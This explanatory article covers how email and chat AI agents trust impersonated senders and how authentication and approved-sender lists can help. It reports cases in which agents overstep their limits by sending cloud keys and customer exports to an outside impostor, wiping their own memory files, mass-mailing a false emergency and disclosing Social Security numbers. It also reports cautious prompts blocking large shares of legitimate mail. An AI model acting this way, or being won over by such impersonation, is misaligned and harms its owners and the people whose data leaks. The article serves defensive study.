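# How email-reading AI agents come to trust impersonated senders, and how verified identity and approved-sender lists prevent it

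## How an email agent decides who is writing

An email agent is a program that uses a language model to read a mailbox and can act on what it finds there. Depending on its permissions, it may answer messages, search files, update records or make payments. It acts on behalf of an owner (a person or an organisation) and exchanges messages with counterparties such as colleagues, customers, suppliers and strangers. The agent may be allowed to share sales figures with a colleague but not with a stranger, so it needs a way to decide who sent a message before it does anything consequential.

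Suppose a firm's agent handles mail from suppliers, and a message arrives under the name of Marta Lind, who has looked after the firm's account at Norvale Castings for six years. It says that Norvale has changed banks and the next payment should go to a new account. The greeting is the one Marta always uses, and the invoice number is correct. The agent can't tell from the wording whether Marta sent a routine request or someone else is trying to steal the payment.

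### What the receiving server checks

Before any agent reads a message, the firm's mail server receives it with several claims about its origin, which may not agree. The sending machine gives an envelope address, which mail servers use among themselves and readers rarely see. The message itself has a From line, which contains an address and, in front of it, a display name such as "Marta Lind". The sender can type anything as the display name. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, observed that a machine putting mail into the system can also use any domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) in either address.

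Three later standards add checks, and people refer to them together as email authentication. All three test domains.

Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. The list is stored in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope address and checks whether the connecting machine is on that domain's list. A pass means that the domain's owner allows that machine to send for it. SPF does not check the From line, so a sender can put his own domain in the envelope, pass the check, and still show the reader Norvale's address. Kitterman warned that such a pass might give users a false sense of security. SPF also authorizes machines rather than individual people, so it generally cannot distinguish between two employees who share a mail server.

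With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a domain cryptographically signs some or all of a message, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the domain publishes in the DNS. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), a valid signature means only that the domain accepts some responsibility for the message and that the signed content has not changed since signing. The signer can be the author's employer, a relay or a mailing list instead of the author, and its domain does not have to match any address in the message.

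DMARC ties those two results to the From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version, which dates from May 2026. The receiving server extracts the domain from the From line and looks in the DNS for a DMARC record that covers it. If there is no record, the server stops without a verdict. Otherwise, the message passes if SPF or DKIM has validated at least one domain that aligns with the From domain. Under strict alignment, the two domains must be identical. Under relaxed alignment, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, they need only belong to the same organisation's domain, so mail validated for a subdomain of Norvale counts as Norvale's. Anyone who gains control of a subdomain's records may therefore be able to send mail that passes for the whole organisation.

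The checks give these results for four versions of the Norvale message, assuming every domain involved publishes its records and signs its mail.

| Who sent it | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, through Norvale's server | Pass, for Norvale | Valid, for Norvale | Pass, for Norvale |
| A stranger with his own server, who writes Norvale's domain in the From line | Pass, for the stranger's domain | Valid, for the stranger's domain | Fail: neither domain aligns with Norvale's |
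| A stranger with a webmail account and the display name "Marta Lind" | Pass, for the webmail provider | Valid, for the webmail provider | Pass, for the webmail provider |
| Another Norvale employee using Marta's address, if Norvale's server lets him | Pass, for Norvale | Valid, for Norvale | Pass, for Norvale |

DMARC catches the forged domain. The webmail message correctly passes, because the provider did authorise the use of its own domain, but somebody has to notice that this domain has nothing to do with Norvale. Herr and Levine put display-name attacks outside DMARC's scope, along with the authentication of anything other than a domain. They also note that the underlying checks do not validate the part of the address before the @ sign, so the colleague using Marta's address gets through. Kitterman left that problem to the mail service, which can restrict each user to his own addresses,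 and to message cryptography such as PGP or S/MIME, which can verify an individual. Messages from lookalike domains and stolen mailboxes also pass all three checks.

A failure doesn't prove forgery either, because legitimate mail fails when a forwarding address relays it or a mailing list alters it. Herr and Levine therefore tell receiving servers not to reject a message solely because the domain's owner asked for rejection. Since servers may deliver failing mail, a message's presence in the inbox is weak evidence that it passed any check, and an agent has to look up the result.

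The receiving mail server records which authentication checks it ran, and their results, in a header called Authentication-Results. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) describes the header as meant for programs that filter mail or show the results to readers in a more legible form. An email agent's software is one such program. A sender can add a header with the same name to a message, and the header often has no built-in protection. The receiving organisation therefore has to remove any incoming copy labelled as its own, and the agent's software should accept only results from a server it has reason to trust. The software should not rely on results inside a forwarded attachment, because the message has left the organisation's control and come back.

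### What reaches the model

Even if the firm's server has a correct verdict on the Norvale message, the agent may not use it, because the language model does not open the mailbox itself. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into the model, a mail service that stores the messages, and a framework between them. The framework fetches messages, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions the model selects. The model receives only the text that the framework passes to it.

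A program that requests a message from Gmail chooses how much of it to receive. Google's *Format* lists the options: the identifier and labels alone, those plus the headers, or the full message in either of two encodings. A developer can easily fetch everything and then pass along only a name, a subject and a body, since that makes for a short and tidy prompt. Google's *REST Resource* lists ten top-level fields for a Gmail message, including permanent identifiers for the message and its thread, but none for the sender. The From line and the authentication results are further down, among the headers.

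Chat platforms usually identify senders more reliably than email does. They give each account an identifier that its holder cannot edit and show a changeable display name beside it. The closest equivalent in email is the sender's address, but it is a reliable identifier only when an authentication result supports it.

Wu and colleagues write the material on which the agent decides at step *t* as

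$$C_t = \langle P_{sys}, I_u, M_t, \Omega \rangle$$

where $P_{sys}$ is the standing instruction from the developer, $I_u$ is the owner's current request, $M_t$ is whatever mailbox content the framework has retrieved so far (bodies, headers, attachments), and $\Omega$ is the set of available tools, such as searching or sending. From this mixture the model infers what is going on in the mailbox and then selects an action or declines to act. Wu and colleagues were interested in inferences about the mailbox's technical condition, whether it is full or a delivery has failed. They stress that this condition is the model's own interpretation and that the mail service does not report it as a fact. The sender's identity has the same standing. There is no separate slot in $C_t$ for "verified as Norvale". Unless the framework supplies such a fact, trust in Marta forms inside the model's reading of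 the text, together with everything else it infers.

If the framework passes only the display name and the body, an impostor can send the same text Marta would, and no model can tell identical inputs apart. A better model may catch a clumsy impostor through an odd phrase or a wrong invoice number, but an impostor who has seen earlier correspondence can avoid such mistakes. The thread adds little evidence, since the sender's own software writes the headers that mark a message as a reply. Notes that the agent keeps between sessions, its persistent memory, help only if they hold something to compare, such as Marta's address, and the framework also passes the address on the incoming message.

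An agent needs the sender's address, but the address may not be enough. ActiveFence's *Your AI Just Got Catphished* (2025) reports tests of the connectors through which AI assistants read email. The models received the From line with its real address, but still took the display name for the sender's identity when they summarised the message. This happened across several models and connectors. In a few cases the model noticed something wrong with the name, and the testers got past that by adding an instruction to the message. ActiveFence sells security for AI systems and published no counts, so the tests show that the failure happens but not how often. Its sample of what a reader or a connector sees contains a message identifier, a date, a From line and a To line, but no authentication result.

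More information about the sender is lost when an agent summarizes an email. A summary that reads "Marta at Norvale has new bank details" omits the address that might have helped a person spot the fraud. ActiveFence describes a hypothetical finance manager whose agent turns the chief executive's emails into a task list. A fraudulent request to change payment details appears on that list as another task for a person or another agent to complete.

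### Three questions about a sender

The bank-details message raises three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An authenticated domain helps establish the sender's identity, provided someone compares the full address with the one on file. An out-of-band check, in which the firm confirms the request through a separate channel using contact details it already had, helps more. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, recommends such a check to people who receive requests from supposed colleagues or vendors. It also suggests that defenders monitor for display names that do not match the underlying address.

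*How has this sender behaved?* The answer is the sender's record. Norvale's record includes its six years of accurate invoices and any trust score, a number that software raises or lowers according to a counterparty's past conduct.

Permission determines what a sender may request, and the agent's owner can set it by rule before any message arrives. For example, a firm might let a verified supplier move a delivery date by email but let no supplier, even a verified one, change a bank account that way.

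The wording of the mail standards can blur these distinctions. When a message passes SPF, the domain's owner has "authorised" a machine to send mail for that domain. This authorisation covers Norvale's mail server and doesn't determine what Norvale may ask the firm to do.

Norvale's six years of good conduct also count in this message's favour only if Norvale sent it. Herr and Levine likewise put identity before reputation. A receiving organisation may judge the reputation of mail that passes DMARC, because it can reliably connect that mail to a domain, but a message that fails should not affect the domain's reputation.

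Trust expansion means giving a sender more trust than the evidence of the sender's identity supports. The error seems to have no standard name. It happens when an agent decides who a sender is, or what the sender is permitted to do, from the sender's record or from a mere claim. An agent that accepts the message because it reads like Marta's earlier mail uses a record to settle identity. An agent that infers from Norvale's reliability that Norvale may redirect a payment uses a record to settle permission, which is a mistake even when Norvale really is writing. An agent that goes by the display name relies only on a claim.

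MITRE's entry describes impersonation by an attacker, whereas trust expansion is something the recipient does and can happen without an attacker. Suppose Marta did write the message, and the agent changed the account because her name was on it. The money goes to the right place, but the agent has still expanded trust, because it would have done the same for anyone who typed her name. An owner who checks only outcomes won't discover this until someone else uses her name.

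### False requests without hidden instructions

Most published work on attacking email agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page, an attachment or the body of an email so that the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. In agent phishing, the attacker instead poses as someone else and makes a plausible request, which the agent grants. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, draws this distinction in its account of a test in which an agent sent credentials to an outside address because the request came under a colleague's name. Varonis says the practical difference is that defences against injection deal with what the agent parses from data, while defences against phishing verify who is asking before any sensitive action runs. It acknowledges that the two attacks overlap, because a request for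 credentials is in some sense an instruction too.

The bank-details message shows why a filter for hidden instructions does not help. Such a filter looks for text that doesn't belong in an email, such as commands addressed to the model or attempts to cancel its standing orders. The false message contains no such text, and it could match, word for word, a message that Marta might send next week. A filter that checks only the text must treat both messages the same way, so it either lets the thief's through or blocks Norvale's. The two messages differ in where they came from, which the filter does not check.

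Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that a plain request may succeed even more often than a crude injection. Existing injection templates worked on email agents in only 4.58% to 8.13% of their trials. Their explanation is that an injected command has to compete with the developer's instructions and the owner's task, and that it exposes a harmful purpose, which safety training makes the model likely to refuse. A request to update a supplier's details avoids both problems, because such updates are part of the agent's job. This comparison is an inference, since Wu and colleagues did not test false senders.

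Their own attack supports this. It presented the harmful action as routine maintenance for a nonexistent mailbox fault, so that the action looked like part of the agent's duties, and it succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%). Most of the general-purpose defences they tried were ineffective. Some that compare the agent's actions with its task lowered the success rate but did not address the false premise. Adding a step in which the software checked the mailbox's actual state before the agent acted did block the attack. For the Norvale message, the corresponding step is to read the authentication result, compare the address with the one on file and, since the request concerns a bank account, phone Norvale on the number the firm already has.

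## A colleague's name on an outside address: the Varonis test of June 2026

In a test that Varonis reported in June 2026, its researchers emailed an agent from an outside Gmail account under the name of the team lead, "Dan". The test closely resembles the webmail message sent under Marta Lind's name, and in both cases the evidence against the sender was the address.

Varonis researchers built an agent called Pinchy on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that can read mail, browse the web and run commands. Pinchy monitored one Gmail inbox, which the researchers had filled with synthetic company data: cloud keys, customer exports, conversations with colleagues, calendar invitations and ordinary clutter. Within Pinchy, an orchestrator read and classified each incoming email and planned a response, and a worker carried out the plan through a browser, a command line and Google's office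 tools.

OpenClaw takes standing instructions from a file called agents.md, and the researchers wrote two versions. The Generic profile contained only productivity instructions. The Strict profile added an "Email Safety" block that told the agent to be cautious of phishing and to verify senders' identities before acting on requests. The researchers tested both profiles with two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

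### Four messages

Dan's message asked for access to the staging environment, a copy of a company's live system that engineers use for testing, and mentioned a fault in production. Under both profiles, the agent searched the mailbox and sent the outside account everything it found in plain text, including access keys for Amazon's cloud, database connection strings and remote-login credentials.

Another message asked casually for the week's customer export. The agent sent the file outside the company without checking who wanted it, again under both profiles. The file listed 247 corporate customers with their contact details, contract dates and monthly recurring revenue, which totaled about $1.28 million.

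The agent did better against a phishing page. One email offered a $100 gift card through a malicious link. Under the Generic profile, the agent opened the page and tried to redeem the card, but it entered invented credentials instead of real ones. It identified the page as phishing only after the site rejected them. Under the Strict profile, it blocked the attempt immediately. The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* reported this scenario as a plain success for the agent, which is accurate only for the Strict profile.

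In the last scenario, the researchers registered a malicious Google application disguised as a timesheet tool and prompted the agent to grant it access to the account. The agent extracted the address where Google would have sent the authorisation, visited it, judged the site suspicious and stopped before consenting. Both profiles blocked the attack. Varonis still gave only partial credit for this scenario and the gift card one, because visiting a phishing page can expose an agent to whatever the attacker puts on it.

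Under the same Generic instructions, the agent withheld real credentials from an unknown website but emailed them to an unknown address. The obvious explanation is that the name "Dan" led the agent to treat the sender as a colleague. The scenarios differ in too many other ways to prove this, however. Varonis reports no control message making the same request from the same address under an unfamiliar name, which would have tested the explanation.

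Varonis also says that the models consistently caught messages posing as Microsoft, Google or Amazon's cloud service. A model may well have learned Microsoft's domains from its training data, but it can't have learned Dan's address that way, so the owner has to supply it. Varonis's explanation is that agents lack social memory and feel no discomfort at unusual requests. It concludes that they are worse than people at this part of phishing defence and better at the technical part, but the test included no people for comparison. Pinchy also didn't need to know Dan's habits to see that the message came from the wrong address.

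Varonis, which sells data-security products, reports a verdict for each scenario but not how many times it ran each one. A model can respond differently to the same message, so "fail" could mean that it failed every time or only once. The results show that two capable models can fail this way, but not how often they do.

### Why the rule to verify identity did not hold

The Strict profile's rule was text in the model's input, alongside the email it was supposed to govern. The rule could work only if the model applied it to this email, worked out what counted as verification, carried out the check, and stopped the task if the check failed. Nothing in the set-up Varonis describes prevented the model from replying without taking those steps.

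Verification was probably harder than it sounds, because the rule, as Varonis describes it, named no method. A model could treat a familiar name and a plausible reason as enough, or it could write back and ask whether this was really Dan, in which case the impostor would answer. The agent could search a mailbox that held conversations with colleagues, which may have allowed a useful check, but Varonis does not say whether Dan's real address appeared there. The division into two roles may have made things worse. If the orchestrator passed on an instruction to send the staging credentials to a certain address, the worker received a routine task in which the sender's identity was already treated as settled. Varonis doesn't report what the orchestrator passed on, so this is a guess.

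Varonis blames urgency, saying the agent put resolving the production emergency ahead of checking who had sent the message, and acknowledged the violation afterwards in a reasoning trace. That explanation fits Dan's message but not the customer export, where the request was relaxed and the agent still failed.

Later evidence makes urgency look even weaker. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave agents single emails that included the sender's address, and had them choose an action and draft any reply. They generated the emails with instructions that software had repeatedly revised based on a target model's responses. Across 180 trials on six models, emails that used urgency or authority were somewhat more likely to be detected, while emails that presented the request as part of ongoing work were less likely to be. The correlations were weak, with the strongest at 0.24.

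Tan and colleagues then replaced the phishing emails' appeal to ongoing work with authority and urgency. The share of emails for which GPT-5.4 chose a safe action, such as reporting or ignoring the email, rose from 25% to 100%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's share rose from 67% to 100%. Each percentage appears to be based on about a dozen phishing emails, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what Varonis's explanation predicts. Two other experiments had results consistent with this. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent immediately flagged outright requests for credentials, even from trusted senders, and in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents refused to comply with an urgent email from a man impersonating someone else.

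A request that looks like ordinary work may be more dangerous, because nothing in it prompts the model to recall the rule. Dan's message was partly of this kind, since sorting out access during a fault is normal for a team lead.

Both models that Varonis tested also did much better in Tan and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with no more than 9% of the phishing emails in any batch, and GPT-5.4 with no more than 17%. The agents in those tests had no mailbox to search and could not send anything, which may explain part of the difference. Varonis may also have reported a few runs that happened to go badly.

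Other agents have also named their own mistakes, as this one did in its reasoning trace. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw agents for the identity company Okta. When they asked one for the token that gave access to a test Gmail account, the agent supplied it, then immediately warned that the token was now exposed and should be revoked. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes Claude Opus 4.6 entering a user's real password on a fake login page and explaining afterwards how the web address showed that the page was fake. In both cases the model made the right judgement too late. Software that holds a reply until a check has run enforces the right order, which an instruction to check before acting leaves to the model.

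### How much the wording of instructions can change

Varonis compared two profiles on four messages. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested the effect of system prompts at much larger scale. A system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, as agents.md does in OpenClaw. Litvak assembled 2,000 synthetic emails, half legitimate and half phishing. The phishing emails contained real malicious links from public threat feeds in model-written text. Eleven models judged every email under ten different system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions to open a link or block it.

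Six of the prompts ranged from wary to permissive. The table gives averages over the eleven models.

| What the system prompt told the model | Phishing links it let through | Legitimate links it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Process the inbox efficiently and separate safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Treat shared documents and updates from colleagues as normal | 37% | 32% |
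| Be helpful and avoid blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% |
| Classify the link (no further guidance) | 43% | 23% |
| Save a busy boss time and skip excessive verification | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing links with one of these prompts and 97% with another. Wording clearly matters, and an instruction to be efficient can do a lot of harm without anyone intending it. This is relevant to Pinchy, whose Strict profile added the safety block but kept all the productivity instructions.

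The right-hand column shows the drawback of caution. In a mailbox that receives 1,000 messages, ten of them phishing, an agent with the most cautious prompt would, at the average rates, stop about nine of the ten but also block links in roughly 560 of the 990 legitimate messages. An owner would soon switch it off. More recent models have the same problem. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 caught every phishing email in seven batches, but it also reported between an eighth and just over half of the legitimate emails in each batch as phishing.

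A general warning makes a model more suspicious of every sender because it adds no information about any particular one. Litvak therefore tried a more specific instruction, telling the models to base their decision "primarily" on whether the link's domain was consistent with the sender's. GPT-4o-mini then caught 94% of phishing emails, up from an average of 33% under the six prompts in the table, and blocked only 4% of legitimate mail.

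The improvement disappeared when the attacker controlled both domains. Litvak had included 73 phishing emails in which the sender's address and the link shared one domain. Under the new prompt, the models caught an average of 85% of ordinary phishing emails and 43% of these. GPT-4o-mini caught 30%. Litvak examined 281 of the longer answers in which models approved such an email, and in 98% of them the models cited the matching domains as evidence of legitimacy. The models had done the check correctly, but on information the attacker had supplied. They had also treated "primarily" as "only". The rule also led models to block legitimate emails. Of 100 that linked to another organisation's site, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast 89%.

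Litvak then wrote a prompt that warned about matching domains and let the models override the check when something else looked wrong. Ten of the eleven models caught more of the 73 emails. The share of legitimate mail they blocked ranged from 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 80% for DeepSeek v3.2, so a prompt that works with one model can be useless with another. Three models still let through nine, nine and seven of the ten hardest emails. Litvak concludes that the models lacked information that better phrasing would not supply. He suggests using outside sources of fact, such as a lookup of a domain's age or an organisation's list of approved senders.

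His percentages don't transfer to Pinchy. The models chose whether to open a link, never whether to answer a request for a file. They had no authentication results or earlier correspondence, and Litvak mostly chose fast, inexpensive models. The difference between telling a model to be careful and telling it what to compare does transfer. If the Strict profile had given the company's domain and told the agent to send credentials nowhere else, sending them to Dan's Gmail address would have broken a rule that needs very little interpretation. An attacker could still register a domain that resembles the company's, and the model could still skip the comparison, but the message Varonis sent would have been less likely to succeed.

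### Evidence that better instructions help

Of these experiments, Meller's provides the strongest support for written rules. He tested eight models on 30 workplace scenarios with simulated email, web pages and a password vault, running each scenario three times with a 1,200-word security guide and three times without it. With the guide, critical failures, such as leaking a password, fell from 287 to 10 across all runs. Safety scores ranged from 35% to 92% without the guide and from 95% to 99% with it.

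The guide seems to work because its rules are concrete. It tells the model how to work out who controls a web address before opening the page. A model can do this with the information it already has, but it can't "verify the sender" unless someone has also provided the real address. Even the simple rule to read a document before forwarding it sometimes failed. In one scenario, a user asked for meeting notes with passwords buried in them to be forwarded. Without the guide, all eight models forwarded the notes. With it, six reliably refused, GPT-4.1 Mini refused in two runs out of three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed every time.

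Meller wrote for 1Password, a password-manager company with an interest in agents that handle passwords safely. His article doesn't report how often the guide made models refuse legitimate requests, which is the first thing a reader would want to know given Litvak's figures. The article also contains a second, conflicting summary, in which critical failures across six models fell from 65 to 2. Both versions show a large improvement, but neither includes results against an attacker who had read the guide.

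Varonis makes a similar claim for its own Email Safety block, saying it "measurably reduced compromise rates", but publishes no rates. The block appears to be the same one that distinguished the Strict profile from the Generic. If so, it clearly improved the result in one of the four scenarios (the gift card), made no difference in another (the timesheet application), and failed outright in the two where data left the company. Varonis acknowledges that the block was not a complete defence for credentials and says it helped where less was at stake.

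Varonis says the fixes that worked in its testing were architectural, yet it reports an effect only for this block of text. It also recommends restricting mail to addresses the agent has not previously corresponded with, requiring a person's approval before credentials leave the company, and limiting which data the agent can reach according to who triggered the task. These controls would take the decision away from the model. The last would have protected the staging credentials even if the agent had believed Dan completely, because a task that began with outside mail could not have reached them. It depends on software using the address to classify the message as outside mail before the model reads the name.

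## An owner's name in a new conversation: the Agents of Chaos study

Varonis tested Pinchy on separate messages, so it couldn't show whether an agent that catches an impostor once will recognise the same impostor later. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, an agent caught a stranger who had taken its owner's name. The stranger then opened a new conversation under that name, and the agent obeyed.

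The study ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines. Each had its own email account, an unrestricted command line, and files that lasted between sessions. Ash and three other agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People talked to the agents mainly on Discord, a chat service that divides each server into channels. The agents answered routine email themselves and referred odd messages to their owners. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often while acting as people with no authority over them.

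### One name in two channels

Ash's owner was Chris, a member of the research team. Another member, acting as a stranger, repeatedly asked Ash in a Discord channel for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to cooperate further with that account, and said such requests should go to Chris.

The stranger changed the account's display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. The account identifier stayed the same, and Ash noticed the discrepancy and refused.

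The stranger then started a private channel with Ash, still using the name Chris. This time Ash inferred from the name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, and checked no further. When asked, it began preparing to shut itself down. On the stranger's instructions it also wiped the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. Finally, it changed its name and reassigned administrative access. The web edition of *Agents of Chaos* dates the attack to 10 February.

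Nine days later Natalie Shapira, another of the researchers, used the same method to tell Ash about an invented emergency that defamed someone, and instructed it to spread the news. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and people beyond it. Within minutes, recipients were asking Shapira what was going on. The emails came from Ash's real account, so they would presumably have passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. The impersonation happened on Discord, where the recipients couldn't see it.

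### What Ash knew in each channel

A language model starts each conversation with no information from earlier ones unless software supplies it. OpenClaw does this by adding certain files to the model's input on every turn, including the agent's operating instructions and a page about its owner that gives the owner's name. It adds a file of long-term memories only in private sessions. It also keeps daily logs, but the model seems to see them only if it follows an instruction to read them. The researchers found memory between sessions fairly unreliable in practice.

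Ash therefore probably entered the private channel with a note that its owner's name was Chris. It probably had no note of Chris's account identifier, since *Agents of Chaos* proposes adding the identifier to the agent's standing instructions, next to the name, as the remedy.

| What Ash had to go on | First channel | New private channel |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's name, from its files | Yes | Yes |
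| The stranger's display name, "Chris" | Yes | Yes |
| The stranger's account identifier | Yes | Probably |
| Earlier messages to compare it with | Yes | No |
| Its own refusals and suspicion | Yes | No |

The identifier probably reached the model in both channels, because another agent, Flux, saw its own identifier attached to its own Discord messages. Flux didn't recognise the identifier and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing. An identifier is useful only to an agent that knows whose it is. Ash could work out the owner from the conversation in the first channel, but had nothing to match the identifier against in the new one.

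Ash also lost its suspicion, and the study can't show which loss mattered more. Perhaps Ash compared identifiers in the first channel only because it was already wary of that account. A test in which a stranger claimed to be Chris at the start of a shared channel might have settled this.

Ash could write to its own files, so it could have saved a warning about the account, but agents don't reliably do this. In another case, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was probing both of them, and Mira announced that it would stop granting her requests of that kind. The web edition of *Agents of Chaos* reports that Mira's memory files contained no lasting entry for this policy, so Mira's next conversation may well have begun without it.

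Putting the owner's identifier in the standing instructions would have given Ash something to check senders against in every conversation. But the model would still have had to do the checking, and Varonis's Strict profile failed at that step. Ash could also edit its own instructions, so a stranger who got past the check once could have told it to replace the identifier. Software that compares identifiers before the model reads a message avoids relying on the model to check, and it also prevents this replacement if the agent can't change the stored identifier.

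### From Discord channels to email threads

An email agent can lose evidence in the same way if its framework starts a new session for every thread or message. For example, the firm's agent might refuse an impostor posing as Marta Lind in one thread because the sender's address is wrong. Unless something outside that thread records the refusal or Marta's real address, the impostor can send a new message and the agent will have no record of the first attempt.

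Starting a new conversation is also easier by email than on Discord. The stranger in the study could reach Ash because the researchers had let people other than Chris into the Discord server. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it as often as they like.

An agent may also lose evidence within a single long conversation, although the study didn't test this. When a conversation nearly fills the model's input, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important and then compresses the conversation, which could remove an address the agent looked at weeks earlier.

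Email has no permanent identifier like Discord's, and an impostor can use a new webmail account for each attempt, so recording a fraudster's address is of little use against the next message. Saving Marta's real address works however many accounts the impostor opens, provided the agent consults it in every thread and checks the authentication result.

A sender may also offer to fill in what the agent has forgotten. Aditya, a researcher with no authority over Ash, spoke to it in a shared channel and later moved to a private one, where Ash told him it had no memory of their earlier conversation. He gave it a transcript, and Ash immediately apologised for the mistakes in it. The transcript seems to have been genuine, but Ash accepted it without checking it against anything. Email makes it easy to give an agent a false record, because replies usually quote earlier messages and the sender can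 edit the quoted text.

### Strangers who used their own names

Aditya had contacted Ash about some of his emails that had gone missing. Ash's mail software had been failing, and Aditya criticised the agent until it apologised. In the private channel he first asked for a list of his own messages, which was reasonable. He then widened the request to related mail from colleagues, and then to everything that had arrived since the previous day. Ash gave him a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, Ash returned the text of nine emails that were unrelated to him.

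*Agents of Chaos* attributes this partly to the urgency he conveyed. The gradual widening of his requests may have mattered as much, since each one looked like a small extension of the help Ash was already giving.

The researchers tested disclosure more directly with an agent called Jarvis, which managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny. They planted emails in the mailbox containing a Social Security number, a bank account number and health information. Aditya introduced himself to Jarvis on Discord, mentioned Danny by name, and said he needed help with a project that was due soon. Jarvis listed six recent emails, then supplied their contents, including the Social Security and account numbers. When he asked it to check that the list was complete, it returned 18 conversations, one of them a personal letter about Danny's health and relationships.

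Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but sent it unredacted when Aditya asked for the email that contained it. The refusal evidently depended on what the request mentioned, and who was asking made little difference.

In both cases, Aditya used his own name and was a stranger to the owner, so better authentication would only have confirmed that a stranger was writing. Ash and Jarvis misjudged what he was permitted to do. Neither having a problem with his email nor knowing the owner's name showed that he was allowed to read the owner's mail.

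Doug was more careful in one exchange with Aditya. When he asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, Andy, it became suspicious and refused, but it also revealed Andy's private email address. An impostor could use that address to write to Andy directly or to make a false message more convincing.

### An impersonation by email that failed

The agents did better in the one case where a researcher claimed by email to be an agent's owner. On 3 February, Gabriele Sarti wrote to Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy. He said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the impostor until Andy recovered them. Both agents immediately identified the message as a manipulation attempt and refused.

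They were right to refuse, because an unfamiliar address and an unsupported story are very weak evidence that the owner is writing. Sarti then offered other proof, such as a photograph or answers to personal questions. Doug replied that accepting methods under Sarti's control would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". *Agents of Chaos* calls this reasoning sound, but notes that it would also shut out an owner who had really lost his accounts.

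The agents' own verification was much weaker. They trusted Andy's Discord identifier, so they messaged that account to ask whether it was still Andy. The reply was yes, and they treated the matter as settled. But Sarti claimed that somebody had stolen that account, and an account identifier doesn't show who is using the account. A thief would also have said yes. The reply was about equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so it gave the agents no reason to believe either.

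Doug and Mira also congratulated each other on reaching the same conclusion, but their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Both used the same model and relied on the same Discord account, so an error in one was likely to appear in the other.

The agents were sensible to refuse the instruction in Sarti's email, which came from an unknown address. They could still have heeded its warning by pausing anything irreversible that Andy's account asked for until they had confirmed his identity through another channel. However, Agents of Chaos observes that agents often can't reach trusted people outside the platforms in question. A pause would also let any stranger obstruct the agent with false alarms, so it would have to cover only a few dangerous actions.

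Doug and Mira were not necessarily better at identifying people than Ash. They had Andy's identifier to rely on, but they also ran on a different model and faced a more obvious trick, since a story about stolen accounts is a familiar kind of fraud. The stranger who called himself Chris in the private channel told no such story and simply acted as the owner.

### How far the findings reach

The study aimed to show that these failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often they do. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not document every failed attempt. The successful attack involved one agent, Ash, running on one model. The study therefore doesn't show whether Ash would accept a false Chris in most new conversations or in very few.

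The preprint of *Agents of Chaos* says that Ash complied with instructions a researcher had planted in a document that Ash consulted, without giving a refusal rate. The web edition says that Ash refused about half the time until the researcher reworded the instructions. It also changes the reported length of a conversation between two agents from at least nine days to about an hour. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeated the nine-day figure. Both editions give essentially the same account of the false Chris.

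OpenClaw's maintainers could also object to how the study set up the agents. The project's security recommendations say that its agents are not meant for several users, and that people the owner doesn't trust should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. The web edition acknowledges that the researchers ignored this advice. They also removed default limits on the command line and let the agents rewrite their own instructions. The study is therefore weak evidence of how OpenClaw behaves when set up as its developers intend. It also tested no other platform, so it can't show that OpenClaw handles identity worse than its competitors.

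The objection is strongest against the Discord cases. If only Chris can reach Ash, Ash can safely assume that whoever is speaking is Chris, and a missing identifier does no harm. An owner who connects the same agent to a mailbox loses that protection, because anybody can send messages to it. Pinchy had a single inbox and no Discord server shared with researchers, and it still sent the staging credentials to a sender impersonating Dan.

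## What an agent grants a trusted sender: the ClawSafety benchmark

Pinchy sent credentials to someone impersonating Dan, and Ash wiped its files for someone impersonating Chris. Each agent first accepted an impostor and then carried out a damaging request. *ClawSafety*, a benchmark that Bowen Wei and seven co-authors published in April 2026, tests only the second step. Its hostile emails come from colleagues the agent already knows, and it measures how much the agent grants them.

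### How the test works

The benchmark has 120 cases in five professional settings: software engineering, financial operations, healthcare administration, legal work, and DevOps (running a company's servers and software releases). In each setting, the agent works in a simulated workspace of 50 to 60 files, with an email archive, chat logs, meeting notes and four or five colleagues.

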